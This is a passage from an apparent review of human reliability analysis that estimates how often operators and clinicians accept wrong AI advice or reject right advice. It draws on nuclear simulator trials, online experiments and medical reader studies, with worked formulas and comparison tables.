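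The consequences of each event matter most for a safety analysis, and on average they were nearly the same with and without AI. The possible consequences were air entering the tank, a plant shutdown, an overheated reactor, or a safe state. In the third event, when many alarms went off at once, people with AI became less accurate and found the work harder. Abbas and colleagues conclude that failure becomes more likely once a situation is too complex for the operator to follow the suggestions precisely. That would raise r, because operators who can't keep up with good advice depart from it, as do those who disagree with it.

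The advice was never deliberately wrong, so the experiment gives no estimate of a. Abbas and colleagues treated the calculated settings as "ideally optimal" and measured how far each person's settings differed from them. This measure is close to r, but it isn't a count. Larger differences went with slower reactions and recoveries, though people who were already struggling may also have been less able to follow the suggestions.

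The lower situation awareness did little visible harm in these runs, where the suggestions were good. It could matter a great deal when a suggestion is bad, because the operator would have less independent understanding of the situation to check it against. As with DISKET's narrower search, this is a plausible cause of a high a, but nobody measured the size of the effect.

### Why trust scores and clicks are poor substitutes

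*Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes how people in the AI group behaved. Many preferred the screen procedures to the suggestions, and some turned to the AI only when they ran out of time to read a procedure properly. Several did not notice a suggestion at first. Others followed the suggestions and the procedures side by side, thought the two conflicted, and stopped using the AI. Amazu and colleagues do not say how many people did each.

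The system had a button for acknowledging a suggestion, which the researchers introduced as a sign of acceptance. Participants often forgot to click it, and some who used the AI skipped crucial steps, so an acceptance rate calculated from clicks would count some accepted suggestions as rejected and possibly some abandoned ones as accepted.

Questionnaires about trust have a similar weakness. Abbas and colleagues describe one participant who relied on the procedures instead of following the AI, and failed, yet gave it a higher trust score than a participant who had followed it. They attribute this to the participant thinking, in hindsight, that the AI's advice would have worked. Someone whose behaviour counts towards r can therefore still report high trust afterwards.

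The observer's questions may also have drawn participants' attention to the AI. During each event, an observer asked participants what they thought was happening and what they intended to do. The observer also asked the AI group what the suggestion was about and whether it was clear, and the questions could start as early as the second minute. A person who has overlooked a suggestion is likely to look for it when asked about it. In a real control room nobody would ask, so more suggestions might go unread.

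One result in the experiment is close to a count of rejected advice, but the advice came from a human. In the third event, the supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm alone, and none of them did. Under a strict definition, everyone rejected the advice. The rejection rate could be far lower if dealing with the reactor alarm while also attending to other alarms counts as acceptance. Researchers have to make the same choice for machine advice, preferably before anyone looks at the data.

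### What an error probability would require

The formaldehyde experiment already collected much of what an analyst would need for an HEP:

| Needed for an HEP | What the experiment has |
|---|---|
| Each suggestion, and how long it applied | Suggested settings over time |
| Whether following it was right at that moment | An assumption that it always was |
| Whether the person noticed it | Eye tracking, and answers to the observer |
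| Whether the person carried it out | Clicks, and the average distance from the suggested setting |
| Whether the result was an error | The state of the plant at the end |
| The same event without AI | The group with screen procedures only |

The average distance is the hardest of these to use because it can be the same for someone who followed every suggestion a little carelessly and someone who ignored one completely. A person who is 3 percentage points off throughout has the same average as one who is exactly right 90% of the time and 30 points off for the rest.

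To turn the record into counts, the analyst would first define an opportunity, for example the period from when a suggestion appears until the system changes or withdraws it, and then set a tolerance and a deadline. If the suggested valve opening is 40% and the person chooses 46%, this counts as a rejection with a tolerance of 5 points and as an acceptance with a tolerance of 10. The physics of the plant can help set these limits, since a setting that still restores the tank pressure in time is hard to call an error. Abbas and colleagues have published their data, so someone could probably calculate r this way without running another experiment.

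Estimating a requires some wrong suggestions. Suppose that each of 23 people handles three events with one decisive suggestion per event, and that the suggestion is wrong in one event and right in the other two. This gives 23 opportunities to accept wrong advice and 46 to reject right advice. If 9 people accept the wrong advice, a is 9/23, or 0.39, with a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.6. If people reject right advice 3 times, r is 3/46, or about 0.07, with an interval from about 0.01 to 0.18. The second interval is somewhat too narrow because each person contributes two decisions, and people who reject one good suggestion may be more inclined to reject another.

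The group without AI would show how much of the 9/23 error rate the advice caused. If 5 of 23 people in that group choose the same wrong setting, only the difference, 4/23, is due to the advice.

These results may not apply to operators, because the participants were students who rated their own familiarity with control rooms at about 2 on a scale of 1 to 5. Those with more industry experience tended to prefer the procedures to the AI, which suggests that a and r might both change with experience. Testing this would require an experiment with licensed crews.

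### Overreliance in newer nuclear designs

Work on AI advice for reactor operators has continued in South Korea, much of it on design. *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) presents a display that gives the operator a leading diagnosis and, on request, several alternatives with confidence levels. It also shows the reasons for each diagnosis, whether the plant meets the entry conditions of the matching procedure, and whether any sensor looks faulty. The paper covers the display's design and implementation and contains no error rates.

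Cho and Lee write that such a diagnosis could be wrong if the event is unlike those in the model's training data, if the real plant differs from the simulator that supplied that data, or if an instrument fails. Instrument failure makes it especially hard to estimate a. In the earlier Halden runs, false water levels misled most crews even without an adviser. An AI that uses the same gauge readings could produce the same wrong diagnosis, and an operator who checked its advice against those gauges would find that they agree. Operators could therefore accept wrong advice much more often when a bad sensor causes the error than when the gauges contradict the advice, and an experiment on only one type of failure would miss the difference. Cho and Lee's sensor check is meant to help, but its value depends on operators consulting it.

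In a 2026 conference paper, *A Deliberate Cognitive Friction Framework for AI Overreliance Mitigation in Nuclear MCRs*, Kang of the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) defines overreliance as the uncritical acceptance of AI output. Kang lists accepting a misdiagnosis, entering the wrong procedure and omitting an essential safety action as possible consequences, and proposes deliberately making acceptance a little harder. The main design choice is when the operator sees the AI's conclusion. How strong the obstacle should be depends on the plant's state, the complexity of the information and the time available. Based on their observations, Amazu and colleagues similarly advised that the system should not show its suggestions at once and that operators should rely on their own judgement first.

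Kang's proposal is a framework and includes no measured effect. Its benefit would also depend on r. In the example from the first section, with 5% of advice wrong, a at 0.40 and r at 0.03, the total error probability was 0.0485. If the extra step cut a to 0.30, a rise in r from 0.03 to just over 0.035 would cancel the gain. Such a rise is plausible, because an operator who has to form an opinion first will sometimes prefer it to a correct diagnosis. Accepting a wrong diagnosis may do more damage than rejecting a correct one, in which case the trade could still be worthwhile. A trial would need to measure both rates and the time the extra step takes.

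*Report 5*, part of an online working wiki on AI in nuclear operations, applies three established HRA methods to AI-assisted scenarios. It calls all its numbers illustrative, on the grounds that "no empirical data from nuclear-domain AI evaluations exists as of April 2026". That claim is too broad if expert systems count as AI, since researchers recorded how nuclear operators responded when working with DISKET in 1991 and with COSS in 2016 and 2017. A narrower claim is easier to defend, because neither trial's reported results include a rate at which operators accept wrong advice or reject right advice.

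The wiki's author also recommends adding two branches to the event trees of a plant's risk model, one for whether the AI's recommendation is correct and one for whether the operator follows it. In a sensitivity analysis, which varies the inputs to see which matter most, the AI's reliability and the operator's bias towards accepting its output contributed most to the uncertainty. The inputs were illustrative, so this result depends on the ranges the author chose, but the two branches are the right place for q, a and r once someone has measured them.

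## Online experiments with lay participants and what carries over to professionals

Researchers can recruit far more people through an online platform such as Prolific than they can fit in a control-room simulator. A task such as judging a photograph takes seconds, so each person makes dozens of decisions, and the researchers choose which advice is wrong. These experiments can therefore include the cases of wrong advice that simulator trials lack. But the participants are mostly lay people, and an analyst needs a (the rate at which people accept wrong advice) and r (the rate at which they reject right advice) for people who do the job.

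### Reading a and r from the two usual designs

In the sequential design, participants answer alone, see the AI's advice, and answer again. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, gave each person three practice tasks with the correct answers revealed and then 50 prediction tasks with AI advice. In the other common design, participants see the case and the advice together, and a control group answers without advice.

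Sequential experiments often report a switching rate. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) takes the cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's and calculates how often the person then changed to the AI's answer, separately for right and wrong advice. This is not the same as a, because it leaves out everyone who had already made the machine's mistake unaided. With two options, if a share b makes that mistake at first and a share s of the others switch to it, then

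a = b + (1 − b)·s,

provided that nobody who agreed at first has second thoughts. For right advice, if a share c is wrong at first and a share t of those people switch, then r = c·(1 − t). With b = 0.30 and s = 0.40, for instance, a is 0.58. An analyst who mistook the switching rate for a would put it at 0.40.

In the second design, a is the share of final answers that match the wrong advice, and the control group provides b and c. To estimate switching, *Beyond AI advice* compares the groups case by case. If 60% of the control group disagrees with the AI on a case but only 36% of the advised group does, the acceptance rate is (0.60 − 0.36)/0.60 = 0.40. The paper sets the rate to zero if the whole control group agreed with the AI, although nobody had a different answer to switch from. That lowers the average, so switching rates from the two designs are not quite comparable.

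The second design is also closer to a control room where the diagnosis appears with the alarm. A person who has already committed to an answer may be more reluctant to change it.

### Following more often without judging better

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) gives both rates for an AI that was right on 75% of trials. Participants overrode right advice on 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice on 9.7%, for a total of 30.5%. They therefore rejected right advice at a rate of r = 20.8/75 = 0.28 and accepted wrong advice at a rate of a = (25 − 9.7)/25 = 0.61. Their overrides lowered accuracy from the AI's 75% to about 64%.

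The interface changed both rates. With one version, a was 0.56 and r was 0.32, and with another, a was 0.65 and r was 0.23. People followed the AI's advice more often with the second version, whether the advice was right or wrong. In both versions they accepted right advice only 12 or 13 percentage points more often than wrong advice. The drop in r alone would have made the second interface look like a clear improvement.

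### What the meta-analyses add

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.23). In more than 95% of the systems the human made the final decision, so the results are mostly about AI that advises a person.

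Much depended on who was better at the task. If the AI alone outperformed the human alone, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). If the human was better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who used the same pool of participants and the same AI accuracy for several tasks:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
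|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying bird photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI was wrong in 27% of cases. For the birds, people with AI made errors in 10% of cases, so a was at most 0.10/0.27, or 0.37. For the reviews, the 31% error rate is compatible with any value of a. If people accepted every wrong recommendation, r was about 0.05, and if they accepted none, r was about 0.42. A meta-analysis of overall accuracy has the same limitation, so it can't provide either rate.

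Two years later, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images. In *AutoAnalysis*, they had AI agents find the papers, read them and extract the data. The pattern was much the same across 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of human and AI alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 results allowed the second comparison. The researchers themselves checked just 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check.

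The 2024 analysis found no significant difference between types of participant, but the 2026 analysis found that crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did. The later result is exploratory, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. Crowdworkers may also have had different tasks, and only an experiment that gives both groups the same task can rule out that explanation.

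### Tutors and online participants

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, ran such an experiment with 47 trained tutors and 48 people from Prolific. Participants read what a tutor had said to a student and judged whether it was effective praise. Each participant judged 20 responses with each of five interfaces, one of which had no AI. The AI was wrong on four of the 20.

| What participants saw | a, tutors | a, Prolific | r, tutors | r, Prolific |
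|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI (same errors made unaided) | 0.516 | 0.536 | 0.251 | 0.223 |
| AI's verdict | 0.660 | 0.755 | 0.206 | 0.134 |
| Verdict and written reasons | 0.750 | 0.797 | 0.156 | 0.115 |
| Verdict and highlighted text | 0.654 | 0.792 | 0.202 | 0.099 |
| Verdict, reasons and highlighting | 0.718 | 0.839 | 0.160 | 0.083 |

When shown only the verdict, the Prolific group accepted wrong advice more often and rejected right advice less often than the tutors did. Applying the control-group calculation to these averages suggests that about 30% of the tutors who would otherwise have disagreed with wrong advice went along with it, compared with 47% in the Prolific group.

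The tutors were no better than the Prolific group at the task without AI (70% correct, against 71%), so greater skill can't explain why they resisted the advice more. Chen and colleagues suggest that the reason was the tutors' scepticism or their confidence in their own expertise. Age may also explain it, since the tutors averaged 22 years and the Prolific group 39.

The tutors were more independent, but their total error rate with the verdict was 0.2 × 0.660 + 0.8 × 0.206 = 0.297, compared with 0.258 for the Prolific group. If a and r stayed the same, the tutors would have the lower total only if more than 43% of the advice was wrong. Lay data are therefore not automatically a cautious substitute for professional data. Here they overstate the error rate when the advice is wrong and understate it when the advice is right, so they make the total look too low when the advice is mostly right.

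These rates are also based on few AI errors. Each tutor saw only four wrong verdicts per interface, so each tutor figure for a comes from 188 decisions. In three of the four, the AI had marked good praise as ineffective, so a mostly measures acceptance of that kind of mistake.

### Students and licensed operators on the Rancor simulator

Reactor research offers a closer match to the analyst's population, though without any machine advice. Rancor Microworld is a simplified reactor simulator that one person can operate on a laptop. Park, Boring and colleagues (2022), in *Human Unimodel for Nuclear Technology to Enhance Reliability (HUNTER) Demonstration*, compared 20 professional operators with 20 nuclear engineering students on this simulator. Each person worked through six scenarios with paper procedures, three routine and three involving a fault or accident. Students made 0.009 errors per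 task and operators 0.006, a ratio of 1.5.

That ratio depends on how much practice the students have had. Yang, Park and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation of Students' Learning Effects*, brought 16 students back for four sessions, about two weeks apart, and compared them with operators from earlier work:

| Group | Errors per task | Ratio to operators |
|---|---|---|
| Students, session 1 | 0.0236 | 4.0 |
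| Students, session 2 | 0.0125 | 2.1 |
| Students, session 3 | 0.0075 | 1.3 |
| Students, session 4 | 0.0067 | 1.1 |
| Operators | 0.0059 | 1 |

From the second session on, the students no longer differed statistically significantly from the operators, although 16 students are too few to rule out a modest difference. The operators had not had four sessions of practice, and might have improved too. Still, a correction factor for using students instead of operators could be anything from 4 to almost 1, depending on when the researcher stops training the students.

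The students also rated their own situation awareness much higher than the operators rated theirs, even in the first session, when the students made four times as many errors. Yang and colleagues suspect overconfidence. If students were equally sure of themselves when an adviser disagreed with them, their r would probably be too high. Rancor had no adviser, so it could not test this.

### Possible causes of the difference

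A person who often knows the answer without advice should catch more wrong advice and recognise more right advice, so skill should lower both a and r. The bird and review results fit this, since people combined well with the AI on the task they were good at. Less skilled people have more to gain from right advice. One chest X-ray study states its finding in its title, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*. But skill doesn't always protect against a machine's failures. *Analyzing Barriers and Enablers for the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* summarises a reanalysis by Povyakalo and colleagues of 50 professionals reading mammograms, in which computer aid was associated with a fall of 0.145 in the share of difficult cancers that the six best readers caught.

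An operator who knows that a diagnostic program confuses leaks with blockages should accept fewer of those mistakes, which would lower a, but may also start to reject correct leak diagnoses, which would raise r. Evidence from online experiments is indirect. In the 2024 meta-analysis, showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference to performance, but a and r may still have changed. In the tutoring experiment, written reasons raised a and lowered r, while overall accuracy hardly changed. Participants in a 20-case session can't learn a tool's faults the way a daily user does, so the effect of long experience with a tool remains untested.

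**Stakes and accountability.** People who have something to lose should check more, which should lower a. The effect on r is harder to predict, because someone who has to justify every departure from the machine will reject right advice less often, while someone who has to answer personally for the outcome may reject it more often. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) tested payment for accuracy in a series of five experiments in which the advice was usually wrong. Without payment, people with access to AI were correct about a third as often as people without it. With payment, they asked for advice less and answered more accurately, but they were still much less willing to admit ignorance than people who had no AI. This supports the expected fall in a, at least for small stakes. However, losing a bonus is much less serious than losing an operating licence,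 and neither the tutoring experiment nor the Rancor studies varied accountability.

**Share of wrong advice.** People who see the machine fail often should trust it less, so a should fall and r should rise. Experiments include failures far more often than anyone would tolerate in a plant. If the reasoning is right, they understate a and overstate r for a reliable system. The measured rates can't confirm this because they come from different tasks. Online participants accepted 76% of wrong verdicts when 20% of the advice was wrong, and 56% to 65% in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, when 25% was wrong. Chen and colleagues probably raised a by making sure that the first five verdicts were right, which they did so that early mistakes would not destroy confidence in the AI.

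**Feedback.** Frequent wrong advice can reduce trust only if people find out that it was wrong. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people learned the correct answers and adjusted to how reliable the assistant was. In the second, they did not learn the answers, and an assistant that had argued for the wrong answer four times in a row was about as persuasive on the final trial (89%) as one that had been right four times (90%). Feedback should therefore lower a for a bad adviser and r for a good one.

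Earlier experiments did find some adjustment without feedback. Pescetelli and Yeung (2021) traced it to people trusting advisers who confidently agreed with them, which works only to the extent that people's own judgments are right. Professionals who know their job could therefore judge how reliable a tool is without being told the answers, while novices would mostly learn to trust tools that made the same mistakes they did. Neither of the paired comparisons tested this.

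More time to check should lower a. In the tutoring experiment, people spent 6 or 7 seconds on each response when they saw only the AI's verdict and 10 to 13 seconds when they also saw reasons or highlighting, yet a did not fall. They may have spent the extra seconds reading the explanation rather than checking the verdict. Chen and colleagues leave open whether busy teachers would skip the explanations and follow the AI. To find out, researchers would have to vary the deadline and keep the display the same.

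### Directions, ratios and rates

The direction of a large effect is the safest result to carry over from lay participants to professionals. In both groups of the tutoring experiment, wrong advice produced more errors than no advice, and written reasons raised a and lowered r. The direction of a small effect may differ between groups. With highlighting, a was slightly lower among the tutors and slightly higher in the Prolific group, and the overall effect on a was not significant.

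A ratio between two conditions would be more useful, because an analyst could apply it to a rate measured with a few professionals. The case for doing so is that a constant difference between groups cancels out. If professionals accept wrong advice k times as often as lay people in every condition, then

(k·a₂)/(k·a₁) = a₂/a₁,

and nobody needs to know k. Human reliability analysis already relies on this whenever it applies one multiplier for stress or a poor interface to many kinds of worker. The Idaho researchers plan something similar for the Rancor data. Yang, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental Analysis of the Effects of Simulator Complexity on Human Performance*, propose to measure the gap between students and operators, the gap between two simplified simulators, and the gap between a simplified and a full-scope simulator. They would then infer how operators perform in a full-scope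 control room from what students do on a laptop.

However, k may change with the condition, and Rancor is a clear example. Park and colleagues' averages imply that students spent about 15% less time per task in the fault and accident scenarios than in routine ones, while operators spent about 45% less. A time ratio measured on students would have been badly wrong for operators. The same may be true of errors. Students who reported a higher workload made more errors (a correlation of 0.49), but among operators the correlation was only 0.17 and not statistically significant, so a workload multiplier based on students could be much too large for operators.

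Ratios of a also have an upper limit, because a can't exceed 1. A display that doubles a from 0.30 to 0.60 for lay people can't double a professional rate of 0.66. An odds ratio, which compares a/(1 − a) between conditions, avoids impossible values but still assumes that the condition affects both groups alike.

In the tutoring experiment, adding written reasons to the verdict changed a and r by fairly similar ratios in the two groups. Compared with the verdict alone, a was 1.14 times as high among the tutors and 1.06 times as high in the Prolific group, while r fell to 0.76 and 0.86 times its value. Each person saw so few wrong verdicts that chance could account for these differences.

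Of the results from lay participants, absolute error rates are the hardest to justify applying to professionals. When the task was to judge advice, the Prolific group's r was a third lower than the tutors', even though the two groups were equally accurate unaided. The students on Rancor approached the operators' error rate with practice, but they had studied nuclear engineering and were following written procedures. An analyst with no other data may still prefer a lay figure to a handbook value that predates machine advice.

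An analyst with both kinds of data can use each for what it measures best. Suppose a small study with licensed crews puts a at 0.40 for a plain recommendation, with an interval from 0.2 to 0.6, and the plant wants to add written reasons. The Prolific ratio gives an estimate of 0.42 with reasons added, and the tutors' ratio gives 0.46. The difference between these estimates is much smaller than the width of the crews' interval, so the next experiment should measure the professionals' baseline.

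## Clinical reader studies with correct and incorrect AI advice

Much of the evidence on how professionals respond to wrong AI advice comes from medicine. In a reader study, clinicians interpret a fixed set of cases, such as mammograms or biopsy slides, with and without AI advice. The researchers already know the correct answer for each case, from follow-up or expert agreement, so they can score every decision and sort it by whether the AI was right.

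### How a reader study yields a and r

In the multi-reader, multi-case design, several clinicians each read the same cases twice, once with AI and once without. A washout period of some weeks between readings gives them time to forget the cases. Researchers often randomise who starts with AI, so that practice does not favour one condition.

*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) used a version of this design. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions and decided whether each patient needed a CT scan. The first session had no AI. In the other three, they saw sham AI results that were wrong for 12 patients, with eight false alarms and four missed findings. Each session with AI therefore produced 72 readings with wrong advice and 468 with right advice.

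Because there are only two possible answers, the wrong-advice acceptance rate a is the share of errors among the 72 readings with incorrect advice, and the right-advice rejection rate r is the share of errors among the 468 with correct advice. The session without AI shows how often the same radiologists make the same mistakes unaided. Only 24 of the 72 readings concern missed findings, so an estimate of a for missed warnings alone would be very imprecise.

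Many clinical tasks have more than two possible answers. In these tasks, the error rate after wrong advice is only an upper limit for a, while the error rate after right advice still equals r.

### Why hundreds of readings can be worth a few dozen

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists each read 20 brain scans twice. The researchers used the 360 readings as their sample size and compared it with a required minimum of 208. This treats the readings as independent, but a radiologist who trusts the software too much will make similar mistakes on many scans, and a convincing false alarm will mislead many radiologists.

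If R readers each read C cases, the effective number of independent readings is 1 divided by

ρ_reader/R + ρ_case/C + (1 − ρ_reader − ρ_case)/(R·C),

where ρ_reader and ρ_case are the shares of the total variation that come from differences between readers and between cases. Suppose that nine readers see ten cases with wrong advice, and that the shares are 0.1 and 0.2 (illustrative values). The 90 readings are then worth about 26 independent ones. With 90 readers instead of nine, the 900 readings would be worth about 46, and no number of readers could raise this above 50. More readers can't make up for a shortage of cases in which the AI was wrong.

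The effect is visible in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, a study of 259 hospital clinicians by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025). Of these clinicians, 125 each saw inaccurate AI predictions for three patients, which makes at least 375 decisions. They were right in 50% of these decisions, with a 95% interval of 36% to 65%, about as wide as 46 independent decisions would give. The statistical model used to calculate the interval allows for differences between clinicians, patients and the conditions to be diagnosed.

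In the same study, accuracy fell 12 percentage points from the unaided level (p < 0.001). The aided and unaided decisions came from the same pool of patients, so much of the uncertainty about case difficulty cancels out in the comparison. A reader study can therefore measure the effect of advice much more precisely than the absolute error rate that goes into a risk model.

### Two experiments from 2023

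The best-known figures come from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, a standard set of categories that helps doctors decide what to do next. A simulated AI suggested the correct category for the first ten mammograms, which built up trust, and a wrong one for 12 of the next 40. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) gives the sizes of the study's three groups of radiologists.

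| Radiologists | Error rate, wrong suggestion | Error rate, right suggestion (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Very experienced (5) | 0.55 | 0.18 |

Radiologists' accuracy varied greatly with experience when the AI's suggestion was wrong, but hardly at all when it was right. When the suggested category was too high, inexperienced radiologists also shifted their ratings further toward it than the others did. But the experiment had no readings without AI, so it is unknown how many of these errors the suggestions caused.

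Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing a patient's respiratory failure. Each clinician saw two written cases without AI, as a baseline, and six with it. In three of the six, the predictions came from a deliberately biased model. According to Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one such model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over.

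The error rate was 27% without AI, 24% with the standard model and 38% with the biased one. Half of the clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that the model had used. In the biased cases, the heat map could reveal that the model was relying on something irrelevant, such as low bone density, but the error rate with it was 36%, not significantly different from 38%. These rates only approximate a and r, because the standard model is sometimes wrong and the biased one is sometimes right, for example when it diagnoses pneumonia in an 80-year-old who does have it.

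### Errors that real software makes

Several later studies used mistakes that an AI had actually made. In the 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians chose treatments for the same three conditions. On the conditions that the model tended to get wrong, their error rate was 38% without AI and 50% with it. Each treatment was a yes-or-no decision, so b (the share who make the machine's mistake unaided) is 0.38 and a is about 0.50. By the switching formula from the previous section, the AI misled about 19% of those who would otherwise have decided correctly. The result confirms the harm found in 2023, and the size is similar, at 12 percentage points compared with 11.

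As a remedy, the researchers also tested hiding predictions likely to be wrong and telling the clinician that the model "defers to you". The overall error rate fell to 45%. However, 42% of the patients who needed a treatment then went without it, compared with 31% when clinicians had no AI. An error rate measured without AI may therefore be wrong for cases in which the AI abstains.

Kim, Schramm and colleagues showed radiologists false alarms from commercial software that a Munich practice uses to find aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. Ten of the 20 scans contained at least one false alarm. For each one, the radiologists could recommend no follow-up, another MRI scan, or an invasive examination of the vessels. The table shows how often they recommended either kind of follow-up, which was an error in these cases.

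| Radiologists | Without AI | With the false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (3) | 10 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced (3) | 11 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Very experienced (3) | 11 of 30 | 9 of 30 |

The inexperienced radiologists accounted for all of the harm, but they also gained the most from AI. They missed 31% of the real aneurysms without it and none with it.

An AI's genuine mistakes are often ones that people make as well. The clearest example is a randomised crossover trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, a 2026 paper on an AI system that helps pathologists diagnose lung tissue. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. The pathologist gave the same wrong diagnosis in 93 of those 120, so a was 0.78. But in 81 of the 93, the pathologist was also wrong without AI. In the other 12, the pathologist was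 right without AI but gave the AI's wrong diagnosis with it.

Those 12 readings can be reported as 0.2% of all assisted readings, 10% of the readings with wrong advice, or at least 31% of the readings in which the pathologist had been right unaided and the AI was wrong (at most 39 readings). Comparing "automation bias rates" between papers therefore requires checking the denominators first.

The trial's totals can also be used to estimate r. Pathologists with AI made errors in 460 readings, 93 to 120 of them with wrong advice. That leaves 340 to 367 errors in 5,144 readings with right advice, so r is about 0.07. Although the pathologists accepted most of the wrong advice they received, rejecting right advice caused about three quarters of all their errors.

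*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025) is a smaller crossover study in which eight pathologists read 115 slides of throat biopsies. Of these, 39 showed invasive cancer, and the AI missed it on six. With AI, the pathologists missed the cancer in 19 of their 48 readings of those six slides, an error rate of 0.40. On the cancer slides the AI classified correctly, their error rate was about 0.06. Across all 39 cancer slides, they still had fewer misses with AI (35) than without it (about 54).

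One pathologist rejected the AI's diagnosis of a mild precancerous change and chose a severe one, which was closer to the correct diagnosis but still wrong. Counting this as acceptance would overstate a. The AI's stated confidence was low on all six slides, but the less experienced pathologists still followed its advice.

For numerical judgements, an analyst must again decide how far off an answer has to be to count as wrong. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then with AI two weeks later. Wrong advice overturned a correct estimate at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate. On average, the AI's number influenced the final estimate almost as much as the expert's own first number. Many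 experts therefore probably chose a number between the two, neither accepting nor rejecting the AI's advice.

### Physicians with a language model

Two randomised trials tested doctors who could consult ChatGPT. The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output. Half received unaltered advice from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The leading diagnosis was correct 90.5% of the time in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

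These averages appear to cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups had good advice. If the whole gap arose in the other three, the error rate there was about 38%, or 46% after statistical adjustment. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT. The value of a would therefore be higher for physicians who read the advice than for all those who had access to it, and a risk model needs to specify which value it uses.

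*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later preprint, describes a trial with 72 physicians in which ChatGPT-5.1's advice again contained errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. That group's diagnostic reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The score combines cases with right and wrong advice, so it can't separate a from r.

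*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 radiology residents on 15 invented breast cases, presented as written reports. Each case came with an AI estimate of the cancer risk, and half of the estimates each group saw were wrong. Residents in their first three years chose the wrong management in 55% of cases with a wrong estimate and 23% of cases with a correct one. For residents in their fourth and fifth years, the rates were 11% and 9%.

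### Why the rates differ so much

| Study | Readers | Wrong advice | Error rate, AI wrong | Same cases unaided | Error rate, AI right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 | 12 of 40 cases, planted | 0.73 | Not measured | 0.19 |
| Jabbour and colleagues, 2023 | 457 | 3 of 6 cases, planted | 0.38 | 0.27 (all cases) | 0.24 |
| Jabbour and colleagues, 2025 | 259 | 3 of 6 cases, genuine | 0.50 | 0.38 | Not in the main results |
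| Kim, Schramm and colleagues | 9 | 10 of 20 cases, genuine | 0.48 | 0.36 | About 0.03 (missed aneurysms) |
| Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues, cancer slides | 8 | 6 of 39 slides, genuine | 0.40 | Not given as a rate | 0.06 |
| Lung pathology trial | Pathologists | 120 of 5,264 readings, genuine | At least 0.78 | At least 0.68 | 0.07 |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | 20 | Half of cases, planted | 0.33 | Not measured | 0.16 |

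The two highest rates after wrong advice probably have different causes. In the lung trial, most of the errors would have happened anyway, because the AI failed on slides that were also hard for people. In the mammography experiment, the researchers chose which suggestions would be wrong, so we have no similar reason to think those cases were unusually hard, and the suggestions may have caused most of the errors. The AI's own errors are a better source for a risk model because they preserve the link between which cases are hard for the AI and which are hard for people. Planted errors are better for studying how advice influences readers, if the study also includes unaided readings.

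Error rates also depend on how easily a person can spot the AI's mistake. The wrong risk estimates for the breast cases differed from the correct ones by at least 33 percentage points, and a written report had already described the lesion. The senior residents seem to have noticed the errors, since their median confidence in the wrong estimates was 1 on a scale of 1 to 5. The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment had more training than the residents, but they had to find the contradiction in the image themselves and made far more errors.

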